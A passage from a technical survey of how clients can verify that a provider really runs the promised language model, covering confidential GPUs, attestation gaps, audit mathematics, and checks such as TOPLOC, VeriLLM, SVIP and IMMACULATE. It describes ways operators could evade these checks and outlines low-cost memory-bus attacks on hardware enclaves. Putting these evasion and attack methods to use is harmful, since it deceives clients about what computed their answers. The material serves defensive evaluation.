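Sources disagree about whether the GPU encrypts its own memory. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, say that it stores the weights as plain data and uses a firewall to block unauthorised reads. *CloakLM* (2026) says the same of both the Hopper and Blackwell generations. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) agrees about Hopper's H100 but says that Blackwell's B100 encrypts its memory, and Asad and Grunseid also describe the weights there as encrypted. The firewall account is more likely to be right, because *Confidential LLM Inference* appeared when no cloud company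 offered the B100 in confidential mode, and Asad and Grunseid measured speed without auditing security.

### What attestation establishes

A valid report establishes that particular software started on a genuine chip in a particular configuration. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee what the device computes afterwards. To trust that an answer came from the right program, the client has to assume that the isolation holds and that nobody has taken over the program since it started. NVIDIA notes that attestation typically happens once, at startup, so it doesn't delay individual requests. But this also means that the accepted measurement stays the same if an attacker later exploits a bug in the serving program.

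NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists risks that its design does not cover, including application bugs and denial of service (an operator can always refuse to run the program or shut it down). The design also leaves the customer to protect the network connections between applications and any storage outside the sealed area.

Sealed hardware also doesn't protect against hostile inputs, because it runs the model unchanged and so produces the same wrong answer. It does make white-box access harder to get, which helps for the reasons given in the first section.

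The measurement may not identify the model. If the approved program loads whatever file the operator supplies, a client can verify the program and still receive answers from a cheaper model. To prevent this, the program has to check the hash of the weights, or accept only a file encrypted under the model owner's key in a way that exposes changes. To rule out substitution, a client therefore needs to know what the measured program does, which usually requires someone trustworthy to read its source code.

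Attestation has another gap when a model runs on several GPUs. On servers with NVIDIA's B300, the operator's software divides the network that connects the GPUs among customers. Yin and Wang found that a customer can verify the virtual machine, each GPU and the reported health of the connections, but not the software that set up the network or the routing tables that determine where the traffic goes. NVLink encryption limits what an operator could do with this control, but the customer still has to trust the operator's network software.

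Clients should also check a machine's configuration, not just whether it is labeled "confidential". In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested a confidential machine on Google Cloud with Secure Boot disabled. Secure Boot prevents a machine from starting unsigned software. They were measuring speed and did not claim the machine was fully secure, but a customer could rent a similar one without noticing that Secure Boot was off.

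### How much speed it costs

NVIDIA claims that its confidential mode reaches "up to 98%" of normal inference performance, but its published table shows some larger losses. For Qwen3.5-397B on B300 GPUs, throughput (tokens produced per second) fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous users. NVIDIA took these measurements itself, using software changes designed for confidential mode.

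Other teams have found both smaller and much larger losses. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) reported almost no overhead for a model with 70 billion weights on an H100, and more for smaller models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly switched one H100 between models and found 45–70% more throughput in normal mode than in confidential mode. The 2026 tests on single models fall mostly between these results. The table gives every loss as a share of normal throughput, so some figures are lower than the published ones. Wang and colleagues, for example, give gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by throughput in confidential mode.

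| Tests | GPU | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 | Several models swapped in and out | 31–41% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B at fixed request rates | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Four models under heavy load, default settings | 13–28% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen3-8B on one GPU, unpatched software | 34–39% |
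| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Patched software on one GPU | Under 1% with short answers, up to 6.5% with long prompts and long answers |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Patched software on several GPUs, long answers | About 1.5% on four, about 3% on eight |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B, patched software | 1.0–7.5% |

Asad and Grunseid's results vary by a factor of more than ten on the same hardware, mainly because of the software. Their tuned results broadly support NVIDIA's claim. However, they work for Confidential.ai and Yin and Wang work for Phala, and both companies have an interest in confidential computing. Wang and colleagues are from Mozilla. Yin and Wang had the B300 for a limited time, and most of their figures come from single runs.

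The measured slowdown also depends on the baseline. With default settings, Yin and Wang's B300 produced 3,550 tokens per second in confidential mode and 4,522 in normal mode. Turning off one scheduling feature raised the confidential figure to 4,104. This is only about 1% below normal mode with the same feature off, but 9% below normal mode at its best. The 9% figure is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to switch.

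Averages can also hide a drop in how many requests a machine can usefully handle at once. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-A3B's throughput stopped rising at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with about 40 in normal mode. They suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity as a starting point for similar machines. That extra capacity would matter to a cloud company's budget, but proving every answer would take far more computing.

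### Where the time goes

The delays come from communication between the main processor and the GPU, not from the GPU's arithmetic. In Yin and Wang's tests, a B300 GPU multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed.

Asad and Grunseid measured the cost of sending the GPU one command: 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, which encrypts the command. They report that vLLM, a common serving program, sends about 185 commands for each round of new tokens, so the extra time should be

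185 × 12.25 µs ≈ 2.27 ms.

In their test of a model with 9 billion weights, each round took 4.51 milliseconds normally and 6.79 in confidential mode.

The extra time hardly depends on how much work each command starts, so it adds about 50% to a round of 4.51 milliseconds but only 15% to one of 15 milliseconds. This explains why the 2024 study found lower overheads for larger models. *EnclaveX* (2026) similarly found that larger batches and longer inputs reduced the relative overhead on an H200. Although Wang and colleagues found a higher overhead for the larger of their two models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, its rounds may have been short because it uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token.

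The remedy is to send fewer commands. A serving program can record a whole round as one "graph" and start it with a single command. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per round, Asad and Grunseid found that this reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04. Real serving programs usually split the round into several graphs, so more of the overhead remains.

Copying data also takes time. In normal mode, a serving program copies the finished tokens back to the main processor while the GPU starts the next round. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for each copy to finish while the GPU sits idle. These waits caused the 34–39% losses in the table, and moving them to a separate worker removed almost all of the losses.

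Yin and Wang blame the slowdown more on copying than on commands. In their test, 1,138 small transfers each took 44 times as long as usual, which accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. They used a different model and many more simultaneous requests, so each explanation may be correct for its own set-up. Faster GPUs lose a larger share of their performance, because the arithmetic takes less time while the delays stay the same. With similar workloads, Yin and Wang lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300.

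When a model is spread over several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them slows it further. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption slowed these transfers by 10–18%. The effect on the model's overall speed depends on how often its GPUs exchange data. On eight GPUs, their tuned system slowed by about 14% when answers were only 256 tokens long, because processing the prompt requires a lot of traffic between GPUs and makes up a larger share of the work when the answer is short.

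Loading a model takes longer too, which explains the poor results of Martínez Ibarra and colleagues. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B into a confidential B300 with the default program. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by preparing eight GPU sessions in advance and sending parts of the model through all of them at once.

### Slalom: a small enclave and an untrusted GPU

Before confidential GPUs existed, a TEE meant a sealed area of the main processor, called an enclave, and enclaves were far too slow for large networks. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) has the enclave send each matrix multiplication to an ordinary GPU and compute the rest of the network itself. The enclave checks the GPU's products with Freivalds' method, so an operator who changes them will almost certainly be caught.

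To hide the client's data from the GPU, the enclave blinds it with random numbers. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by the weights W. Before the request arrives, the enclave picks a random r of the same size as x and computes Wr. It later sends the GPU x + r, gets back W(x + r), and subtracts the stored value:

W(x + r) − Wr = Wx.

All the arithmetic is modulo a prime. In an example with the prime 101, the weights are (3, 5), the input is (4, 7) and the random numbers are (40, 95). The enclave has already computed 3 × 40 + 5 × 95 = 595, which is 90 modulo 101. It adds the random numbers to the input and sends the GPU the result, (44, 102), which is (44, 1) modulo 101. The GPU returns 3 × 44 + 5 × 1 = 137, which is 36 modulo 101. The enclave subtracts 90 and gets −54, which is 47 modulo 101 and matches the true product, 3 × 4 + 5 × 7 = 47.

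Since r is completely random, so is x + r, which therefore reveals nothing about x to the GPU. This works only if the enclave uses each r once. If it reused r for a second input, the GPU could subtract one blinded input from the other and get the difference between the real inputs.

Blinding lets the enclave do work in advance, when no client is waiting, but it doesn't reduce the total work, because computing Wr takes as much work as computing the layer itself. Slalom can protect the client's input and the correctness of the answer, but it can't keep the model secret, because the GPU needs the weights in readable form. In a data centre, a confidential GPU removes the need to split the work between an enclave and a GPU, but splitting it is still useful where the fast chip has no sealed mode.

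### Partial shielding on phones and small devices

Many phones and small devices have ARM's TrustZone, which divides the processor into a Secure World for a small amount of trusted software and a Normal World for everything else. The Secure World often has too little memory for a whole model, so designers run only the layers they consider sensitive there and the rest in the Normal World. *Pelta* hides the first layers this way to conceal gradients, while most other designs are meant to prevent copying of the model.

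This protects the weights better than it protects the predictions. Whoever controls the Normal World can change the exposed layers, feed false values to the hidden ones or replace the final answer. Kiri and colleagues compared four earlier TrustZone systems (DarkneTZ, ShadowNet, ASGARD and SecureQNN) and concluded that none lets an outsider detect a forged result. They were promoting a rival design, but most of the earlier systems had a different aim.

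Moving more of the software into the Secure World is also risky. The program that runs the model is large and may have bugs, and an attacker who exploits one there could reach the device's most important keys.

VECODI, the design by Kiri and colleagues, addresses both problems on microcontrollers, the tiny processors in sensors and appliances. It runs the inference program outside the Secure World but protects it during execution. The Secure World first checks the program and the exposed weights against stored hashes, decrypts the private weights and locks the memory that holds the program and all the weights. When an authorised request arrives, the Secure World turns off interrupts so that no other software can run, unlocks the memory and starts the program. When the program finishes, the Secure World locks the memory again and signs the result.

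The signature covers the program, the model's identity, the request, the output and a counter that prevents reuse of old results. This is a proof of execution, which is stronger than attestation because it ties a specific output to a completed run. Unlike the cryptographic proofs in the previous section, it requires the verifier to trust the device's hardware as well as the mathematics. The inference program can read the camera or sensor itself, so malware in the Normal World cannot replace the input before it reaches the model. The supplier can also limit the number of runs, which makes it harder to copy the model by querying it many times.

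Kiri and colleagues tested VECODI on a board with 64 kilobytes of secure memory, using an image classifier of about 76 kilobytes. Excluding the signature, the protection added 0.83 milliseconds to a run of 1,161 milliseconds, or 0.07%. They excluded the signature because their comparison system would also have to sign its results. Signing takes another 230 milliseconds, so a signed answer takes about 20% longer than an answer from an unprotected device. VECODI needs 1,523 lines of trusted code, compared with 34,865 if the whole inference program ran in the Secure World.

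The design assumes that the supplier wrote the inference program correctly and that nobody physically attacks the device. It also keeps interrupts off for more than a second, which may be unacceptable in a device that has to respond quickly to other events. For a slow sensor, though, VECODI provides evidence about each prediction with little overhead, which the earlier partial designs do not.

### Encrypted weights that an attacker can still change

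Encryption stops an attacker from reading the weights, but not necessarily from changing them. Counter mode, a common way to encrypt memory, shows why. The chip combines a secret key with a number derived from the memory address to produce random-looking bits called the keystream. It encrypts a weight by flipping the weight's bits wherever the keystream has a 1, and decrypts it by flipping the same bits back, so if an attacker flips a bit of the encrypted weight, that bit is also flipped in the decrypted weight.

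Take the 8-bit weight 5 from the earlier example and an arbitrary keystream:

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Weight (5) | 00000101 |
| Keystream | 10110010 |
| Stored ciphertext | 10110111 |
| Ciphertext after the attacker flips its top bit | 00110111 |
| Decrypted weight (−123) | 10000101 |

The attacker never learns the keystream, but flipping a ciphertext bit flips the same bit of the decrypted weight, which is as damaging as a flip in unencrypted memory. An attacker who knows the original weight, perhaps because the model is a lightly altered public one, can also choose the new value by flipping every bit where the two values differ.

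In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) acknowledges this weakness in his own design, which is for phones and other devices whose main processor and AI accelerator share memory. He showed why such devices need protection by copying every weight of three models from the shared memory of an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, using ordinary administrator rights and without exploiting any bug.

Tessera keeps the weights encrypted in shared memory and decrypts them 64 bytes at a time on their way into the accelerator. Counter mode suits this because the keystream depends on the address, not the data, so the chip can compute the keystream during the memory read. On the Xavier, computing the keystream took 16.8 nanoseconds and reading the memory took 43.2. Naskar projects that Tessera would reach 98.4% of the maximum memory speed, but nobody has built the chip, and his model leaves out some of the delays in real memory.

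He calls the lack of protection against changes "a security-critical gap" and sketches a remedy in which each 64-byte piece would get its own message authentication code, or tag. If the weights and the tag did not match, the chip would stop before the damaged weights reached the accelerator.

A model has too many tags to keep on the chip. ResNet-18, at 46.8 megabytes, would need about 731,000. Naskar therefore proposes an integrity tree. The tags stay in ordinary memory, and the chip hashes them in groups, then hashes those hashes, and so on until a single root hash remains. Only the root has to stay inside the chip. Any change to a weight or a tag produces a different root, even if the attacker puts back an old weight together with its matching tag.

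If each group had two members, checking one piece of ResNet-18 could take 20 hashes. Keeping the upper part of the tree on the chip would reduce that number, but the checks would probably still make Tessera slower than projected. Naskar has not designed or timed these checks, so Tessera currently keeps the model secret but does not protect its predictions. Naskar considers this the most urgent gap to close before anyone uses Tessera in a product.

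### Releasing weights only to approved machines

A model owner who sends weights to a customer's data centre can use attestation to control where the model runs. In NVIDIA's design, the customer receives an encrypted model, and a program inside the confidential virtual machine requests the decryption key from an outside key server. The server sends the key only after attestation succeeds.

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE published Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for such arrangements. The model owner signs a list of conditions that a machine must meet. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the machine first requests a single-use challenge from the key server. Its attestation ties together this challenge, the measurement of the running software and an encryption key specific to that launch. The server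 checks the certificates and signatures, including whether any have been revoked, and checks that the attestation is fresh. It then encrypts the model's key so that only that launch can decrypt it.

The owner can withdraw access if the conditions change. The owner can easily refuse a key for the next launch, but a machine that has already decrypted the weights will stop only if its software carries out the command to stop.

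The scheme mainly serves the model owner, but it can also help a client. For example, a hospital that runs the approved software with the owner's encrypted weights has good evidence that it is using the right model. A client who reaches the model through someone else's service still has to check the attestation, because the machine that answered the client's question may not be the one that received the key.

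OPAQUE's public tests provide little evidence about real hardware. The reference code passes all 91 checks that come with the standard, but these checks test the protocol's logic with artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The public demonstration runs the key server and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. OPAQUE reports that it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but a model owner would have to repeat the test on the machines it plans to use.

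Even a perfect implementation would depend on the chip's signing key staying secret. Help Net Security notes that physical attacks on confidential-computing chips are well documented, and that the key server cannot tell a genuine chip's signature from one made by an attacker who has extracted the key. Such an attacker could obtain the weights on an ordinary machine and sign reports that name the approved software while running different software.

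## Fourth view: re-run a sample of the work and compare

Supporters of spot checks argue that re-running a small random sample of requests is enough for most clients, without a proof of every answer or a chip whose signing key nobody can steal. Operators mostly cheat to save money, and swapping models on a handful of requests saves almost nothing. An operator has to cheat often to profit, and a small sample will then soon expose it. If an operator that is caught also loses a deposit or its customers, even a small chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average. Spot checks also let the service run on ordinary GPUs at nearly full speed.

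### How many checks are enough

Let q be the audit rate (the share of requests that somebody checks), c the share on which the operator cheats, and d the test power (the chance that a check recognises a cheated answer). A request exposes the operator only if the operator cheats on it, the auditor picks it and the test works, which has probability qcd. Over n requests, the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − qcd)^n.

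With q = 1%, c = 10%, d = 1 and n = 3,000, this is 1 − 0.999^3,000, or about 95%. The auditor has checked only about 30 requests, of which about three were bad.

*IMMACULATE* reaches the same 95% with a test that recognises only 1% of cheated answers, but it needs 3,000 audited requests. If the auditor checks 1% of the traffic, the service will have answered 300,000 requests by then. A weak test can therefore be good enough for a busy service, but it takes a long time to detect cheating by a service with little traffic.

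The formula assumes that the operator cannot tell which requests the auditor will check. Some operators may recognise test questions, so it is safer if the operator commits to a record of every answer before the auditor chooses which ones to check.

Now let g be the gain from cheating on one request and P the penalty for each detected cheat. The operator expects to lose qdP per cheated request, so cheating stops paying when

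P > g/(qd).

Suppose an operator saves 0.1 cents per request by substituting a cheaper model. If 1% of requests are audited and the test always detects the cheaper model, a penalty of just over 10 cents makes substitution unprofitable. If the test detects only 1% of the substitutions it checks, the penalty must exceed $10. The best argument for spot checks is that such small penalties are enough, but they deter only an operator that has something to lose. An anonymous provider can abandon its account and return under another name, so a network of such providers needs to take a deposit in advance.

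False alarms limit how large the penalty can be. If the test wrongly flags a share f of honest answers, an honest operator loses qfP per request on average. At the smallest penalty that deters cheating, this loss is g × f/d, so a weak test can be fairer to honest operators than a strong one if it raises few enough false alarms. For example, a test that catches 99.85% of cheats and flags 1.9% of honest answers costs an honest operator 1.9% of g per request, while a test that catches only 1.3% of cheats but flags 0.001% of honest answers costs less than 0.1% of g.

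Spot checks offer little protection against an operator who wants to falsify one particular answer, such as one about a medical scan or a large payment. A 1% audit misses a single false answer 99 times in 100, even with a perfect test. If falsifying the answer is worth $10,000 to the operator, the penalty has to exceed $1 million to deter this, which is probably more than any small provider would deposit. The client may also have acted on the answer before the audit.

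### Why checking is faster than answering

Re-running a language model on a finished answer takes about as much arithmetic as writing the answer did, but much less time. The operator's GPU must reread all the weights for each new token, whereas a checker already has the whole text and can process it in a single pass. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a language model trained with the help of untrusted machines, reports that checking is up to 100 times faster than generation. The advantage shrinks when the operator serves many users at once, because each reading of the weights then produces a token for each user.

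Checkers feed the operator's text back into the model and compare the model's internal numbers from the two runs, allowing for some rounding. Comparing the text alone does not work well because a tiny rounding difference can change one token, and everything after it may then differ too.

### TOPLOC: a short record of the largest activations

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the operator record some of the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes for each token. Keeping every value from the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B would take 262 kilobytes per 32 tokens. TOPLOC keeps only 128 values from one token in every 32, plus one set for the prompt. It chooses the largest values because rounding disturbs them least. In a test on 2,000 prompts, the exponents of the 128 largest values matched between generation and checking 99.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for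 all 4,096 values in the layer.

Storing each value with its position would take 768 bytes. TOPLOC instead fits a polynomial through the 128 points and stores its coefficients, which take two bytes each. With two points, the polynomial is a straight line. Suppose the two largest activations are at positions 2 and 5 and have the values 3 and 4. Modulo 11, the line through these points is 4x + 6, since

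4 × 2 + 6 = 14, which is 3, and 4 × 5 + 6 = 26, which is 4.

The operator stores only the numbers 4 and 6. The checker runs the model, finds the largest activations at positions 2 and 5, and recovers the operator's values from the line. A different model would have its largest activations elsewhere, perhaps at positions 1 and 8, where the line gives 10 and 5. Those would match the checker's values only by luck. The real polynomial has 128 coefficients, which take up 256 bytes. Two more bytes hold a number that the checker needs to convert positions, for a total of 258 bytes per 32 tokens.

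A record fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average. Honest runs had at most 28 exponent mismatches across different GPUs and versions of the attention software, while records from the wrong model had at least 125. When the researchers secretly added an instruction to the prompt, the records had at least 67 mismatches, even for a short instruction to praise tacos.

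TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose its limits using the same error statistics, so the tests don't independently measure its accuracy. The gap between 28 and 67 is wide enough that the method probably does catch a different model or a noticeably altered prompt. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic is much smaller, and Ong and colleagues expect that a checker may need the same hardware set-up and attention software as the operator to tell them apart reliably. This is a serious weakness, because lowering precision is one of the easiest ways for an operator to save money.

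An operator can also cheat by having a small model write the answer and then running the promised model over it in a single pass, the same shortcut that makes checking fast. This produces genuine activations, so the record is valid even though the client has received the small model's text. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect this, and they did not test an operator who adapts to the check. To catch it, the checker also has to confirm that the promised model would have chosen those tokens, which is hard when the choice is partly random. *DiFR*, covered in a later section, addresses this problem. *INTELLECT-2* combines TOPLOC with a separate check on how the machines chose their tokens. Its validators can check random batches, paying for valid ones and penalising invalid ones.

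### VeriLLM: a committee of strangers

TOPLOC needs a trusted auditor. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces that auditor with a randomly chosen committee of other machines in the network. If operators compute nearly all answers honestly, a committee member can approve everything without checking and still collect the reward, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma. VeriLLM therefore makes each member commit to its own activations before it sees the operator's results. The network then picks random entries that the member must reveal, and a member that skipped the work will almost certainly reveal wrong values and lose part of its deposit.

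The committee also checks that the model's final scores lead to the token the client received. This should expose an operator who lets a small model write the answer, as long as the service always picks the highest-scoring token or the checker can repeat the service's random choices. Wang and colleagues report catching more than 99.8% of forged outputs.

VeriLLM reports that checking takes about 1% as much computation as inference, but its timings suggest the figure is somewhat higher. In a test with a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, generation took 1,278 milliseconds and the checking pass took 33, or 2.6%. Several machines ran the check in parallel, so the total computation for checking was higher than that. Even so, this method takes far less computation than proving every answer.

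The accuracy figures come from a single model, Qwen2.5-7B, on NVIDIA and Apple hardware. The chosen limits caught 99.85% of attacks, which included running a compressed copy of the model, and wrongly flagged 1.9% of honest runs. Honest operators therefore need a way to appeal.

In the example Wang and colleagues give, an operator earns 6 points for an accepted answer and loses 2 for a rejected one. An appeal to a larger committee leaves the operator with 6 points if it wins and −10 if it loses. If p is the chance of winning, appealing is better than accepting the rejection when

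6p − 10(1 − p) > −2,

which means p > 1/2. An honest operator should therefore appeal, and a cheat should not, as long as most of the network is honest.

The appeal matters because a small committee can easily have a dishonest majority. If 70% of machines are honest, this happens about 22% of the time with a committee of three. By Wang and colleagues' formula, an appeal committee would need about 58 members to be right 99% of the time. Even a large committee may not correct a false alarm caused by rounding on the operator's machine, because every honest member's result could differ from the operator's in the same way.

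### Checks for clients who cannot run the model

A client with an ordinary laptop needs a check that does not involve running the whole model. *CheckNet*, a 2019 system for classifiers, was an early attempt. Its designers compared it to a checksum, a short value that reveals whether a file has changed. CheckNet adds little computation and needs no special hardware. In tests, it scored a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one in 88–99% of random pairs, depending on the model and the attack. At the lower end of that range, a client who wants few false alarms has to let many manipulated answers through.

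*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar check for open-weight language models. A trusted platform trains a small network to predict a label for each prompt from the large model's activations. With each answer, the operator returns about 4 kilobytes of compressed activations. The client uses them to compute the predicted label and compares it with the correct one. The small network has learnt to predict labels only from the promised model's activations, so another model's activations should give a wrong label.

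If the operator can work out the correct label, it can search for numbers that produce that label without running any model. This attack succeeded 99.9% of the time against a simpler version of SVIP. SVIP therefore makes the label depend on a 48-bit secret that the client knows, and gives the operator only a scrambled form of the secret.

Sun and colleagues tested the design against two kinds of operator who adapt. One trains an adapter that converts a small model's activations into imitations of the large model's. This attack succeeded less than half the time until the operator had collected about 400 to 800 prompts under the same secret, depending on the models. The other poses as a client, collects pairs of secrets and their scrambled forms, and learns to reverse the scrambling. This attack recovered no secrets with 10,000 pairs, up to 40% with 200,000 and up to 92% with a million. The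 platform would therefore change each secret after 400 to 600 prompts and retrain the system after 200,000 secrets.

These tests are better than those most other methods have had, but a defence that fails almost half the time is not secure. SVIP also computes its activations from the prompt alone, so an operator could run the promised model once over the prompt, return valid activations and use a cheaper model to write the answer. Ong and colleagues add that an operator who is also a client may obtain the secret directly.

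In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* proposed that the client hide three test tokens, called "sentinels", at random positions in the prompt. The client sets the model's attention so that the sentinels can influence one another but not the rest of the text. The model's scores for the sentinels do not depend on the prompt, so the client can compare them with scores that a trusted party computed in advance.

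The method works only if the operator runs the model on encrypted or otherwise hidden data, because an operator who could see the sentinels would run the right model on those tokens alone. An operator who has to guess the positions of three sentinels has a 1 in 176,851 chance of success with a 100-token prompt, and a 1 in 680 chance with a 14-token prompt. An operator who skips one token will usually go undetected, but saves almost no computation.

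In tests on models with up to 8 billion weights, honest runs differed from the stored scores by a total of at most 10.9. One extra training step produced a difference of at least 471, and 8-bit compression at least 3,499. This separation is unusually clear, but the honest runs varied the batch size on a GPU, which may produce smaller differences than a change of hardware would. The three extra tokens add very little overhead, but clients who don't already keep their data hidden would also take on the overhead of hiding it.

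### IMMACULATE: proving only a sample

None of these methods lets an outsider audit a closed model, so *IMMACULATE* has the operator do the re-run and prove the result. The operator publishes a commitment to a full-precision version of the model. With each answer, it also sends a commitment to the scores it used to choose each token. An auditor sends questions as an ordinary customer and asks for a proof once the answers arrive. The proof shows that the committed scores lead to the returned tokens and the billed token count. It also shows how far those scores are from the full-precision model's scores for the same text.

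A few large differences can reveal lower precision. For a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, the distance exceeded 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) at 0.017% of the choices in honest 16-bit runs. The figure rose to 1.7% in 8-bit runs and to 11% when a model with 8 billion weights replaced the original. The auditor flags an answer if the distance exceeds a set threshold at too many of its choices.

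A single check caught between 42% and 99% of answers from a substituted model, but only 1.3–10.3% of answers from an 8-bit version. If an operator substitutes a smaller model on 10% of requests and the test catches 42% of those answers, about 70 audits give a 95% chance of detection. Detecting lower precision takes many more audits. To protect honest operators, *IMMACULATE* allows up to three flagged answers among 3,000 a day. If the test catches only 1% of the altered answers, this allowance cuts the chance of catching a dishonest operator on a given day from 95% to about 35%. Over a month, though, the operator would almost certainly fail at least once.

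The tests produced no false alarms among thousands of honest answers. The quoted false-alarm rate of less than 1 in 100,000 is an extrapolation from the most extreme honest results, so it is much less certain than the detection rates.

Logging reduces an honest operator's throughput by at most 1%, but each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original inference. For a service that answers 300 million requests a day, 3,000 audits a day would cover 1 request in 100,000. To run the same number of audits, a service with 100,000 requests a day would have to prove 3% of them, which would probably be unaffordable. The prototype also runs its "proof" in a sealed area of the main processor, so it still relies on the chip maker.

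An operator might try to log false scores that look closer to the full-precision model's. *IMMACULATE* argues that this cannot help, because an operator who could compute better scores within the same budget could have used them to write the answer. This argument depends on the operator always running the best model its budget allows, and nobody has tested it against a real attempt to evade the audit.

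| Method | What the check relies on | Extra work | Honest answers flagged | Cheating tested | Operator who adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | A trusted checker with the weights, prompt and answer | 0.26 ms per token to record and 81 ms to check Llama-2-13B | None in tests | Other models, altered prompts, lower precision | Not tested |
| VeriLLM | Public weights and a mostly honest network | 33 ms to check 1,278 ms of generation | 1.9% | Compressed model, early stopping, forged outputs | Fixed attacks only |
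| SVIP | A trusted platform and a secret that does not leak | Under 0.01 s per request | 3.0–4.4% | Models of up to 7 billion weights in place of 13–70 billion | Two attacks tested |
| Sentinel tokens | Hidden inputs and a trusted list of scores | Three tokens, plus the cost of hiding inputs | None in tests | Other, compressed, simplified and retrained models | Guessing odds calculated; close imitations tested |
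| IMMACULATE | Audit questions that look ordinary | Up to 1% of throughput, plus the proofs | Under 0.001%, extrapolated | 8-bit arithmetic, smaller models | Argued, not tested |

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

A network can accept each answer unless somebody challenges it, instead of auditing a fixed share of requests. The operator posts a deposit with the answer, and anyone may re-run the work before a deadline. If a challenger gets a different result, a referee has to decide who is right without repeating the whole computation.

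Suppose the computation has a million steps. The operator and the challenger each commit to their intermediate results, and the referee asks both for the result after step 500,000. If the two results match, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. The referee then repeats this with the middle of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, only one step is left, and the two sides agree on its starting point but not on its result. The referee performs that one operation and takes the deposit of whoever was wrong. Verde, a system from Wang and colleagues, uses this approach for neural networks and recomputes only the operation where the two runs diverge.

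The referee does very little work, and one honest challenger is enough to expose a false answer. But somebody still has to re-run the model before the deadline, and the client cannot treat the answer as final until then. The verifier's dilemma arises again here too. If a check costs 1 cent and a successful challenge earns $10, checking is profitable only when more than 1 answer in 1,000 is false. Challengers who want to make money will stop checking if cheating becomes rarer than that, unless the network also pays them for confirming honest answers.

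Rounding can also cause two honest machines to get different results at an early step, which sends the referee to an operation that both performed correctly. The network can require identical arithmetic on every machine, or it can accept rounding differences up to a set limit at each operation, as in TAO, a system covered in a later section.

Some proposals would use recomputation to verify agreements between companies or countries about how they train and run AI. Data centres would commit to records of their work as they did it, and inspectors would later recompute a random sample on machines that both sides trust. Inspectors can recompute only recorded work, so they would also have to find any undeclared data centres and confirm that the records account for all the computing time on the declared chips.

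## Does sealed hardware hold against the person who owns the machine?

People who disagree about TEEs often have different attackers in mind. A software attacker, such as an intruder or a cloud company's administrator, controls the operating system, the start-up firmware and the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. A physical attacker is an operator who can also open the server and attach equipment to its circuits. Chip makers designed their server TEEs to stop software attackers. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, explains that the only things in the cloud clients have to trust are AMD's chips, firmware and keys, but that equipment on the memory bus or deliberate voltage faults can still break the protection.

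Many users want protection from an owner who can physically tamper with the machine. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) points out that some decentralised networks let anyone join from anywhere with a valid attestation, so users are supposed to rely on the chip instead of trusting the machine's owner. Some AI research also leaves out physical attacks. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting large generative models, excludes attacks that use equipment on the memory bus or physically swapped GPUs.

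### Three attacks on the memory bus

An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and can monitor or alter the encrypted data passing to and from the processor. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues used the unencrypted addresses on the memory bus to learn which parts of memory a program was using. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work estimated the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, which made the threat easy to dismiss.

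Three attacks published in 2025 went much further for $1,000 or less. All three work because current server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically. While the key stays the same, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). Someone watching the memory bus can't decrypt the data but can recognise repeats and match them to values the program was likely to write.

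WireTap targeted Intel's SGX enclaves on third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory. According to SC Media, it extracted the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. The Hacker News (2025) quotes WireTap's discoverers as saying the machine was still in "fully trusted status". The interposers used in WireTap and Battering RAM cost $50 to $1,000, according to Keysight (2025).

Battering RAM is an attack on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on machines with DDR4 memory. It uses an active interposer, which KU Leuven says costs less than 50 euros. The interposer passes the start-up checks and later redirects protected addresses, so the operator can corrupt encrypted memory or put back old contents. On Intel machines, this lets the operator read and write sealed memory and so, in principle, change a model's weights or its answer.

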